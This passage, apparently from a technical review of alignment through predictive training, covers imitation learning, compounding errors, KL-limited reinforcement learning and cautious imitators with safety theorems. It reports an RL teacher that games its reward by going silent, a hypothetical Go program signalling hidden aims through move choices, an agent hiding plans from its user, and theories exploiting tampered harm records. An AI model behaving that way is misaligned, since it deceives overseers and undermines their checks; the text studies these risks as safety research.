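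Part of the concern remains even without a preference for short programs. A commenter on *The Best Way to Align an LLM* imagined running every program that fits in a gigabyte and keeping only those that play the board game Go perfectly. One of these might be an agent with other aims. Whenever it had two winning moves, it could choose between them to serve those aims, for example by spelling out a message to the people watching, and its perfect score would not distinguish it from a program without such aims.

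### Whether imitation can surpass the people imitated

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained only to predict human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it. He reasoned that predicting what someone will write can require more intelligence than writing it.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply. To predict that "8,633" will be followed by "89" and "97", a model has to find the factors, which is much harder for large numbers. Similarly, scientists can write down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model that predicts their paper has to work out the result from the description of the method. Reaching the lowest possible loss can therefore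 require more intelligence than the people who wrote the text had.

This shows that the objective can reward superhuman ability, but not that training will produce it. A model can predict most text well without factoring large numbers. Hubinger and colleagues note that the loss also rewards predicting synonyms, formatting and other details that have little to do with solving difficult problems.

A model also may not use all its abilities in its answers. If a prompt gives the product of two primes and the correct continuation is the factors, the model has to produce the factors to predict accurately. But an accurate prediction of an average student's essay is an average essay, even if the model could write a better one. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that a model that predicts only the present may never show an ability that nobody alive has.

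In some cases, imitation does produce better results than any of the people imitated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its training data. They explain this by low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable outputs more often. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, sampling at temperature T changes it to:

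$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

For example, suppose players in some position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, an accurate predictor also plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.25 about 98%. The players' mistakes differ, so choosing the most common move removes most of them.

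Lowering the sampling temperature also makes shared mistakes more common. If 60% of players make the same mistake and the rest find the best move, a temperature of 0.25 raises the rate of that mistake to 84%. Low-temperature sampling can combine the strengths of many people, but it does not supply moves to which the model gives a low probability. It can make good behaviour more common in the same way. Dearnaley suggests that a model trained on data that is 99% good might behave well more than 99% of the time, for much the same reason that language models spell better than their training text. In the earlier shutdown example, where the AI behaved badly in half of the documents, lowering the temperature would not change the odds.

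Chess is also well suited to imitation because the data cover a very large number of games, the rules never change, and good players often agree about the best move. An entirely new line of research or a new kind of business would have none of these advantages.

### Whether labelled data could replace reinforcement learning

In the comments on Dearnaley's post, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI safety and the brain, argued that there is a limit to how capable predictive training can make a model. People want an AI that can think of an innovative business, found it and raise its revenue to a billion dollars a year, without human help. Byrnes expected developers to keep trying until they succeeded, and he thought they would probably need reinforcement learning. If so, a plan to avoid reinforcement learning would mean never building such systems, and calling it a solution to inner alignment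 would be misleading.

Dearnaley asked why labelled data could not do the same job, and gave a general recipe:

1. Take the system that would have scored the model's outputs in reinforcement learning, and have it sort behaviour into "good enough" and "not good enough".
2. Apply these labels to a large collection of recorded behaviour that resembles what the finished model is supposed to do.
3. Train a model to predict the labelled recordings, then ask it for behaviour with the "good enough" label.

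He claimed that the resulting model would do the same work as one trained by reinforcement learning, but more predictably, because it would not be trying to maximise a score.

Byrnes replied that the second step would fail for the business example. If the plan has to be new, nobody can have recorded anyone carrying it out. Amazon was the first company Jeff Bezos started, and he did not learn to run it from records of other people founding it. Byrnes thinks the human brain uses a kind of reinforcement learning that rates ideas as they occur, and that a person has perhaps a billion ideas in a lifetime. Nobody could label that many by hand, and another person could not understand most of them.

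Dearnaley suggested recording every thought, email and action of a successful founder over several years, and labelling any parts that were unwise or immoral. He agreed with Byrnes that such records are impractical to collect, but pointed out that reinforcement learning would need an equally impractical and accurate simulation of a company with its employees, customers and competitors. He expected developers to begin with an AI that advises chief executives and use it to gather data, or to train a model capable enough to generalise from easier tasks.

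Byrnes also invented a version of chess in which rooks and bishops can move no more than four squares, and asked how anyone could build a superhuman player of it without reinforcement learning. Another commenter answered that it would be easy to change the rules in an older chess program, which chooses moves by searching ahead and has no neural network. Byrnes accepted this and said he should have chosen a variant of Go. The example shows that a program can exceed human ability without reinforcement learning. But the search program doesn't imitate people either, and it works because the rules of chess are simple enough to write down.

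Byrnes also asked how developers could make models equally good at mathematics without using reinforcement learning to reward answers checked by a program. Dearnaley had already said proofs might be an exception, since the checker may have no flaws to exploit. He accepted that some abilities are easier to obtain with reinforcement learning, but was unsure whether it was ever necessary. He mainly objected to using it for alignment.

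His recipe works only if the recordings already contain good enough behaviour. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a million recordings provide a thousand examples. If none succeeds, no recording gets the "good enough" label, and the model has to extrapolate. Developers could have the model make new attempts, label those and train again, gradually reaching behaviour that nobody had recorded. But that would be the repeated filtering described earlier, which differs little from reinforcement learning. Mistakes in the labels could also accumulate over the rounds.

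## How small errors grow in long outputs and under search

Mistakes can also accumulate within a single output. A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far. In training, that text comes entirely from the corpus, but in use the model itself writes more and more of it, so one mistake can lead to a context that was rare in the training text.

### The cost of leaving familiar situations

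Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for models that learn from a demonstrator. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake in a share ε of steps, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. If it then acts alone for T steps, and each step can cost at most 1, its mistakes add an expected cost of up to:

$$T^2 \varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. If errors did not compound, the cost would be 0.1.

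The bound is this high because ε is an average over all the steps. An imitator with an average error rate of 0.001 could get the first step wrong 10% of the time and make no other mistakes in familiar situations. If a wrong first step leads somewhere the demonstrator never went, the imitator might get all 100 steps wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then 10% of 100, or 10.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also cite a less extreme case from Kääriäinen. His formula fits a model that keeps track of whether a switch is on or off by looking at its own last answer. One slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. With an error rate of 0.001, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

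| Steps | Errors do not compound | Tracking a switch | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

The extra penalty is much lower if mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the demonstrator could take over after any mistake and limit the extra penalty to u. Ross and colleagues prove that the total extra penalty is then at most uTε. If u is 3, the total over 100 steps is at most 0.3. But ε here is the error rate in the situations the imitator reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. A skilled demonstrator makes few mistakes, so the recordings may contain few examples of how to recover.

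In DAgger, the demonstrator supplies the missing examples by saying what to do in situations the imitator reaches. After each round, the developers add these answers to the data and train the imitator again. With enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

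Ordinary web text contains many corrections and apologies, so a language model trained on it has some examples of recovery from errors. If developers curated the data by deleting every document that contains an error, they would delete these examples too.

### When length matters less

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, but a longer demonstration also gives the imitator more to learn from. Under some conditions, the total error does not grow with length.

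Consider an imitator that makes predictions by Bayesian inference over many hypotheses about the demonstrator. Assume realisability, which means that the true demonstrator is one of the hypotheses, and let w be its initial weight. The imitator's distribution q is a weighted average of all the hypotheses, so q(x) is at least w times the true probability p(x). It follows that:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] \le \log \frac{1}{w}$$

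Here x can stand for the whole collection of demonstrations. If w is 1 in 1,000, the imitator's total excess loss is at most 6.9 nats. Over 10,000 demonstrations, that averages less than 0.0007 nats each, regardless of their length. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome, such as something going wrong before the end of the task, would then differ by less than two percentage points on average between the imitator and the demonstrator.

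Realisability, the assumption that some model available to the learner matches the data exactly, is a strong one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) study how many times worse the learned model can be than the best available one when this assumption fails. For ordinary next-token prediction, this factor grows with the length of the sequence. A more robust version can keep the growth roughly proportional to length, but no next-token prediction objective can do better in the worst case. The data contain enough information to avoid the growth, so the limit comes from the training method.

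No language model can represent its corpus perfectly, so this second result is closer to real conditions. It is still a worst-case result, and errors may grow much less in ordinary text.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

The Bayesian result also assumes that the imitator can see everything the demonstrator acted on. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what can go wrong when it can't, even if the model's predictions are perfect.

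In their example, an expert faces two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. The model correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the expert has opened one, the model correctly predicts a prize.

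If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. The opened box held the prize in every recording, so the model then predicts with certainty that its own box holds the prize, and it is wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. Ordinary prediction leads to the first of these formulas, but a model that chose the action itself should use the second:

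$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. It belongs in the calculation only if whoever chose the action knew θ. The notation do(a) marks an intervention, an action chosen without that knowledge. In the example, leaving the term out returns the chance of a prize to 50%.

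Accurate medical notes could lead to the same error. Suppose 30% of patients with some complaint have a bacterial infection. Doctors see a test result that the notes leave out, and they prescribe antibiotics to 95% of the infected patients and 5% of the others. A perfect predictor of the notes would write a prescription for 32% of patients. After writing one, it would assign an 89% probability to a bacterial infection and base its further advice on that figure. The true probability would still be 30%, because the predictor wrote the prescription without the test result.

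Adding the test results would help, but adding more notes of the same kind would not. The delusion disappears if the model has access to whatever the expert acted on, or can infer the same information from its observations. Otherwise, the model has to treat its actions as interventions, which requires causal knowledge. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised learning can teach a model to do this if the training signal is counterfactual. DAgger provides such a signal because the demonstrator states what they would have done in a situation the imitator reached.

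Asking a model for a good outcome, as in the earlier gambling example, can cause a similar error. Choosing the outcome is an action, and a model that treats it as an observation may draw false conclusions about hidden facts.

The hidden fact could also be the writer's character. Suppose 1% of writers in a corpus are dishonest and half of their statements are false, while only 0.1% of statements by honest writers are false. After one false statement, the probability that the writer is dishonest rises from 1% to 83%, and the chance that the next statement is also false rises from 0.6% to 42%. This inference is correct for a document someone else wrote. But if a model guessed a birthday and could then recognise the guess as wrong, it might make the same inference about its own text and adopt a dishonest persona, even though the original error came from a lack of knowledge.

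### Repetition and shared errors

Even if errors never compound, a system that acts often enough will eventually fail. If each decision has an independent probability f of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure in N decisions is:

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is 63%. To bring it below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in a hundred million. Developers would need about 300 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident of that rate, and the improvement would hardly change the prediction loss, as with other rare contexts.

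For failures that people can repair, the average rate matters most. For one that nobody can undo, a single occurrence is enough.

In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Dearnaley proposes combining several models because each one is unreliable. Besides majority votes, he suggests debate, cross-checks, and running the same model with different prompts or small changes to its parameters. He points out that people have built working societies out of individuals who are not reliably trustworthy.

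An independent check that stops 90% of failures cuts a failure rate of one in a million to one in ten million. Over a million decisions, the chance of at least one failure falls from 63% to about 10%. Checking every step can also catch a mistake before it compounds.

However, the earlier figures for majority votes assumed that every run fails independently. Suppose each copy of a model is still wrong on 10% of questions, but on some questions all the copies are wrong together. On all other questions, they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then wrong this often:

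| Questions on which all copies are wrong | Three copies | Five copies | 101 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.9% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding copies to a majority vote can't reduce the error rate below the share of questions on which they all fail. When copies are wrong more than half the time, voting makes the result worse. If each copy independently misbehaves in 60% of shutdown scenarios, a majority of five will misbehave in 68% of them.

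Goal misgeneralisation is likely to produce shared errors, because the same gap in the data affects every copy. In the robot experiments by Xing and colleagues, all three models picked up the can of Coke when told to move the spoon, so a vote among them would have unanimously chosen the wrong action. Models trained from different random seeds might share fewer mistakes. But Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' predictions converge across seeds, which suggests this advantage may shrink with scale.

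Deliberate attacks can also make many copies of a model fail in the same way. Dearnaley notes that a suitable attack can override any behaviour that a prompt induces. If every copy has the same prompt, an attack that works on one will probably work on the others.

### Closeness to an imitator

Developers often search for outputs that score well instead of using the first one a model produces. As a safeguard, they can require the result to stay close to a base model that imitates people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this safeguard can fail even if the people in the data would never behave badly.

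Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a trusted demonstrator never takes some harmful action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from demonstrator to imitator is only 0.01 nats, so predictive training has nearly succeeded. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes takes an action the demonstrator never takes.

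If the imitator gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, an agent that always takes that action diverges from the imitator by only 4.6 nats. If the probability were one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. A limit on divergence from the imitator therefore permits any behaviour to which the imitator gives enough probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator leaves room for this in new situations. Like the predictor in Christiano's argument, their imitator favours shorter programs. The proof goes roughly as follows:

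1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator's actions well, and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens. After that, it predicts the actions of an agent that achieves a nearly maximal score.
3. The second program is only slightly longer, so its initial weight is only moderately lower. Because the event has never happened, both programs have predicted the data equally well, and no amount of data has changed the ratio between them.
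4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives some probability to the score-seeking actions. An agent can now take those actions without moving far from the imitator.

The cost of the switch depends on the number of extra bits in the second program:

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. U is the score, E is the event, and vξ combines the agent's target value with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that searches through possible actions. If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the score-seeking agent a probability of about one in a million. This penalty applies only once, however long the agent then continues.

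More training data help only by making new events harder to describe, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent and the base model give to any outcome. If developers limit this distance, the best-scoring agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise the score, even if the base model copies the trusted demonstrator perfectly.

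The theorem describes an imitator that nobody could run. The second program has to search through possible behaviours, which could take far more computation than a transformer can do for each token. nostalgebraist's objection about slow programs therefore applies here too. A real network might still give some probability to simple behaviour that never appeared in its data, and the researchers tested whether this happens.

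### A teacher that learned to be silent

Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral, an open language model, both as the imitator and as the student in a conversation. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to write the teacher's part. The agent's reward was a separate model's score of how positive the student's replies were. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

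With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and the scorer gave empty replies a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its allowance on the first few replies. Once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing the pattern used very little of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent produced the same pattern less reliably.

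In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total divergence allowance, silence was at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore recommend that developers limit the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

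A limit of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the imitator. However, they did not measure how often such behaviour appears in Mixtral's training data.

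The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent exploiting the probability that an imitator assigns to simple, unnatural behaviour, but it does not show that high-scoring behaviour is generally simple. A silent teacher is also unhelpful but not catastrophic. As a remedy, the researchers propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain.

### Search without reinforcement learning

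Predictive training can leave a model with a small probability of unwanted behaviour, so avoiding reinforcement learning does not remove it. Any search that uses a flawed score can amplify that probability. Suppose a model produces some unwanted behaviour once in 10,000 outputs, and the score ranks that behaviour above everything else. If a developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the best-scoring one, it will show the behaviour about 1% of the time. With 10,000 outputs, this rises to about 63%. A user who keeps asking for a new answer until one looks right is running a small search of the same kind.

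A search that chooses among complete outputs needs about 485 million attempts on average to find behaviour that a model produces with a probability of e⁻²⁰. If that behaviour consists of ten stages, each with a probability of e⁻², a search that keeps the right continuation at each stage needs only about 74 attempts in total. The score would have to favour the behaviour from the start, but the silent teacher case shows that a few early choices can be enough to establish a pattern.

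This matters for SafeBeam, which repeatedly discards the continuations most likely to lead to a warning tag. The search removes harmful text if the tag is accurate, but if some kind of harm rarely triggers the tag, repeated selection can favour it over harmless text that looks suspicious. Dearnaley's simpler proposal, generating text once with a "good" label, involves much less selection, unless someone then searches the labelled outputs for the one with the highest score.

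### Systems that keep learning

A commenter on *The Best Way to Align an LLM* raised a different objection, that an aligned language model may not stay aligned once it is part of an agent that learns and reflects. The commenter calls this the alignment stability problem. Curated data can give the model good initial tendencies, but later learning can change how it interprets them.

For example, an agent might conclude that systems like itself are people in the ordinary sense. Its commitment to people's welfare would then extend to AI systems, which its developers never intended. It might also form new goals while pursuing an acceptable one. If a user asked it to make money legally, it might decide to hide its plans because the user would dislike them. Both changes could happen even if the original corpus contained no bad documents.

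One commenter hopes that a capable model with thoroughly trained values would not radically reinterpret them, but finds this very hard to predict. Another argues that whatever developers do to make a model more capable may also change its alignment.

Dearnaley is more optimistic. He believes that if a system starts close enough to full alignment, learning more about what people value will bring it closer. He also argues that any AI able to do scientific research must understand how its own generalisations can fail, and will therefore be less prone to misgeneralisation. The second argument is a good reason to expect fewer factual errors but a weaker reason to expect better values, because a system that understands that its goals differ from the intended ones will correct them only if it wants to.

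A simple model shows how much depends on this disagreement. Let dₜ be the distance between the system's values and the intended ones after t rounds of learning. Suppose each round multiplies the existing distance by r and adds a small new error e:

$$d_{t+1} = r\,d_t + e$$

If r is 0.9, learning corrects a tenth of the distance each round, and the distance settles at 10e. If r is 1.01, each round enlarges the existing distance by 1%, and a system that started with no error would be more than 14,000e away after 500 rounds. Tests before release can estimate the initial distance, but r depends on what the system learns afterwards and how it interprets what it learns.

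## What a guarantee that holds for superintelligence would require

Tests before release can't show how a system will behave after further learning, or in situations that nobody thought to test. This is acceptable for most software, because people notice failures and fix them. A system much more capable than its makers might cause a failure that nobody can undo, so some researchers want a mathematical guarantee before anyone builds one. Several such guarantees exist in theory, but nobody has shown that a current language model meets their assumptions.

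### What the guarantee has to cover

The failures in the earlier sections suggest four requirements:

- *Unfamiliar situations.* The guarantee must hold where the training data contain nothing similar.
- *Very rare disasters.* It must limit the probability of the worst outcomes, not just the average number of mistakes.
- *The system's influence on its inputs.* It must still hold when the system's own outputs determine what it sees next.
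- *The actual network.* There must be evidence that the trained network is the predictor the theorem describes, and not a different one that scores equally well.

High average accuracy on a test meets none of these requirements. Suppose a model answers a million test questions from the same source as its training data without a serious failure. This shows with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about three in a million such questions. But if 1% of the situations it meets in use are of a kind absent from the test, it could fail in all of them, and its overall failure rate would then be 1%. Even three failures in a million is too many if the model makes millions of decisions and one failure is enough to cause a disaster.

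The test also gives the model text that people wrote, so it can't reveal errors that grow as the model continues its own output. D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks with the same score can behave differently outside the test.

Superintelligence adds another problem, because a test needs someone who knows the right answers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger points out that developers can correct a model's faults as long as people can read and judge its transcripts. A system smarter than its overseers might do things too complex for them to understand, with faults too subtle for them to notice. In late 2025, he thought developers had not really encountered this problem yet.

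### A cautious imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that should act much like its demonstrator even in situations its own actions have created. Earlier theoretical work had assumed that the learner could start again whenever a task went wrong. This imitator cannot start again, but it can ask the demonstrator for help at any time, and its training never ends.

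The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability to every action in every situation, and each has a prior weight. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
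3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives. It takes the action with that probability.
4. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability that is left, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Let h be the history so far, Π the set of kept models, and a an action. The probability that the imitator takes the action itself, and the probability θ that it asks for help, are:

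$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h)$$

For example, suppose an office assistant imitates the person who normally handles the messages, and that α is 0.05:

| Model of the demonstrator | Weight | Reply | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 8% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

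The imitator drops model D because its weight of 2% is less than 5% of the total. It then replies 50% of the time, forwards the message 20% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%. It never deletes the message. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average all four models and delete 4% of messages, even if the real demonstrator never deletes any.

As long as the kept models include the true one, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action by itself. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has zero probability, whether the imitator acts or asks for help. This also holds in new situations, where the imitator asks for help more often if the models disagree.

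### What the theorems guarantee

The imitator's safety depends on keeping the true model. Let w be that model's prior weight. Theorem 2 states:

$$P(\text{the true model is kept at every step}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

The true model's weight can fall if the demonstrator does something unusual. But the inverse of that weight does not grow on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls to a thousandth of its starting value is at most one in a thousand.

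Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks for help. If there are |A| available actions, and θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The sum is finite even though the number of steps is infinite, so requests for help must become rare. They may never stop completely.

Theorem 5 concerns disasters. Let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator chose every action, and let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1. If the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, then:

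$$P(\text{bad event, true model always kept}) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

An event that is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts remains unlikely when the imitator acts. The bound falls to zero as p does, but slowly, because p appears inside a logarithm. Unlike theorems about average harm, this one still applies if there is no limit to how bad an event can be.

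The guarantee is much less encouraging when worked out in numbers. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 10⁻¹⁰ and α is 10⁻¹³. The true model then stays in the set with a probability of at least 0.999, but Theorem 1 bounds the sum only by about 2.4 × 10⁵⁰ for each available action. If the imitator asked for help at every step, the sum would equal the number of steps, so the theorem allows it to ask at every one of the first 10⁵⁰ steps. A machine that had taken a billion steps a second since the universe began would have taken fewer than 10²⁷.

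The bound in Theorem 5 depends on this number. With two available actions and a single step, the bound is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than about e^(−8 × 10¹⁶). Written as a decimal, that probability would begin with more than 30 quadrillion zeros.

A simpler limit is more useful for short tasks. An action's total probability is the imitator's own probability of taking it plus θ times the demonstrator's. While the true model is in the set, this total is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability, and so never more than twice as high. Over ten steps, the probability of any event can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1,024, which could raise a one-in-a-billion probability to about one in a million. But over 100 steps, the factor could reach 10³⁰.

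The imitator also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping the true model, in which case the theorems guarantee nothing. To reduce this chance to one in a billion, the developers would have to make α a million times smaller, which would make the bound on requests for help 10¹⁸ times larger.

The imitator did far better in a small experiment. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's simulation, the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The demonstrator answers yes to each with a fixed probability of one-third, two-thirds or 1, which may differ between clients. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client leaves if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

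With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever left. Clients needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator made only about 4% of the choices. If all the models began with equal weight, the upper bound from Theorem 1 would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰ requests, so the bound can be far too pessimistic. But the simulation was set up so that one of the models was exactly right, and the demonstrator's behaviour had a very simple form.

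### The conditions behind the theorems

The theorems assume realisability, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is unrealistic in many settings. They think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the best available model rarely caused disasters, but they haven't proved it. Asking for help works only if the models disagree. If every model makes the same mistake, as all three robot models did when they picked up the can of Coke, the imitator will make it too, without asking for help.

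Developers also have to choose α without knowing w. If α is larger than w, Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. If α is a thousandth of w, the bound in Theorem 1 grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, so setting α lower than necessary makes the bound much larger.

One way to raise w is to have the demonstrator make every choice for a long initial period, then use the weights at the end of it as the new starting weights. If this raised w to 0.1, α could be 10⁻⁴, and the bound would fall from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹⁴ per action. High-quality training data would help in the same way, by ruling out wrong models in advance. It would help less if many of the models made the same predictions on all the data and differed only later, as in most cases of goal misgeneralisation.

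Computation is another obstacle. The imitator's models can be all programs that run in a limited time, so a computer could in principle carry out every step, but in practice nobody could list and update that many models. Developers could train a few networks and treat them as the kept models, but a small group might not include one close to the truth.

Finally, the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator. If the people in the data would cause a disaster with a probability of 1%, the theorem does not guarantee that their imitator is any safer. A large web corpus has many authors, and few people would trust all of them. The demonstrator also has to be available for every query from the imitator, and has to know what to do. In the situations that matter most for superintelligence, there may be nobody who knows the right answer.

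### A limit on more capable agents

A safe imitator of people would not necessarily be superintelligent. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, the study with the silent teacher, Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest using the cautious imitator to restrain a more capable agent, by limiting the agent's KL divergence from it instead of from the ordinary imitator.

The cautious imitator, ν, never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator, μ, as long as it keeps the true model. For any agent π, it follows that:

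$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\nu}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

An agent within a given distance of the cautious imitator is therefore also within that distance of the demonstrator. It can never take an action that the demonstrator has zero probability of taking, because its divergence from the demonstrator would be infinite. A model that predicts like the demonstrator for years and then changes its behaviour, as in Christiano's argument, can't add a dangerous action either. As long as the true model is in the set, such a model can only lower probabilities and make the system ask for help more often.

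The safeguard can be no stronger than a limit based on the real demonstrator. If the demonstrator would take some action one time in a billion, an agent with an allowance of 10 nats could take it with a probability of about 50% in a single decision. Keeping that probability to 1% requires an allowance of about 0.15 nats.

The agent might also find that no behaviour satisfies the limit, and it would then have to refuse to act or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues expect this approach to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best a superintelligence could achieve. They couldn't test it, because nobody has a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator.

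### Listening to the most cautious theory

A system could estimate whether each proposed action would cause harm and block the dangerous ones, instead of copying people. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee in which each member has a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule that member, but any action acceptable to the most pessimistic member must also be acceptable to the one who is right.

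They apply the same rule as the cautious imitator to decide which theories remain plausible. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\text{kept theories}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

For example, suppose three theories with weights of 90%, 9% and 1% put the chance of harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 80%. Their weighted average is 0.9%, so a system that accepts risks below 1% would allow the action. If α is 0.005, the system keeps all three theories and takes the highest estimate, 80%, so it blocks the action.

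The researchers tested this in a game with ten possible actions. An agent collected rewards for up to 25 steps, but the game exploded if a single reward was too high. With a very small α, the system blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the system blocked few actions and the game often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a system that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Choosing α is therefore a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

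The acceptable risk per action also has to be very low. A system that knew the true theory but allowed any action with a 10% chance of harm could still cause harm in 93% of 25-step games. Keeping the total risk per game below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

A more basic difficulty is distinguishing harm from records of harm. One theory might predict that harm has occurred, while another predicts that somebody will record harm. If the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well, however much data there is. This is the same ambiguity as between "get the coin" and "go right". If the records are ever wrong, the theory about records will predict them better, and the correct theory will lose weight.

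Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α will very probably keep both theories until the first failure. If tampering with the records is harmful under the correct theory, the system can then avoid it. Caution can therefore protect against an ambiguity that data can't resolve, provided somebody included the right meaning of harm among the possibilities.

The paper lists several unsolved problems, including how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly. A neural network would probably have to estimate the probabilities, and it would make errors. An agent that searched hard enough for permitted actions might find the errors.

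### Scientist AI

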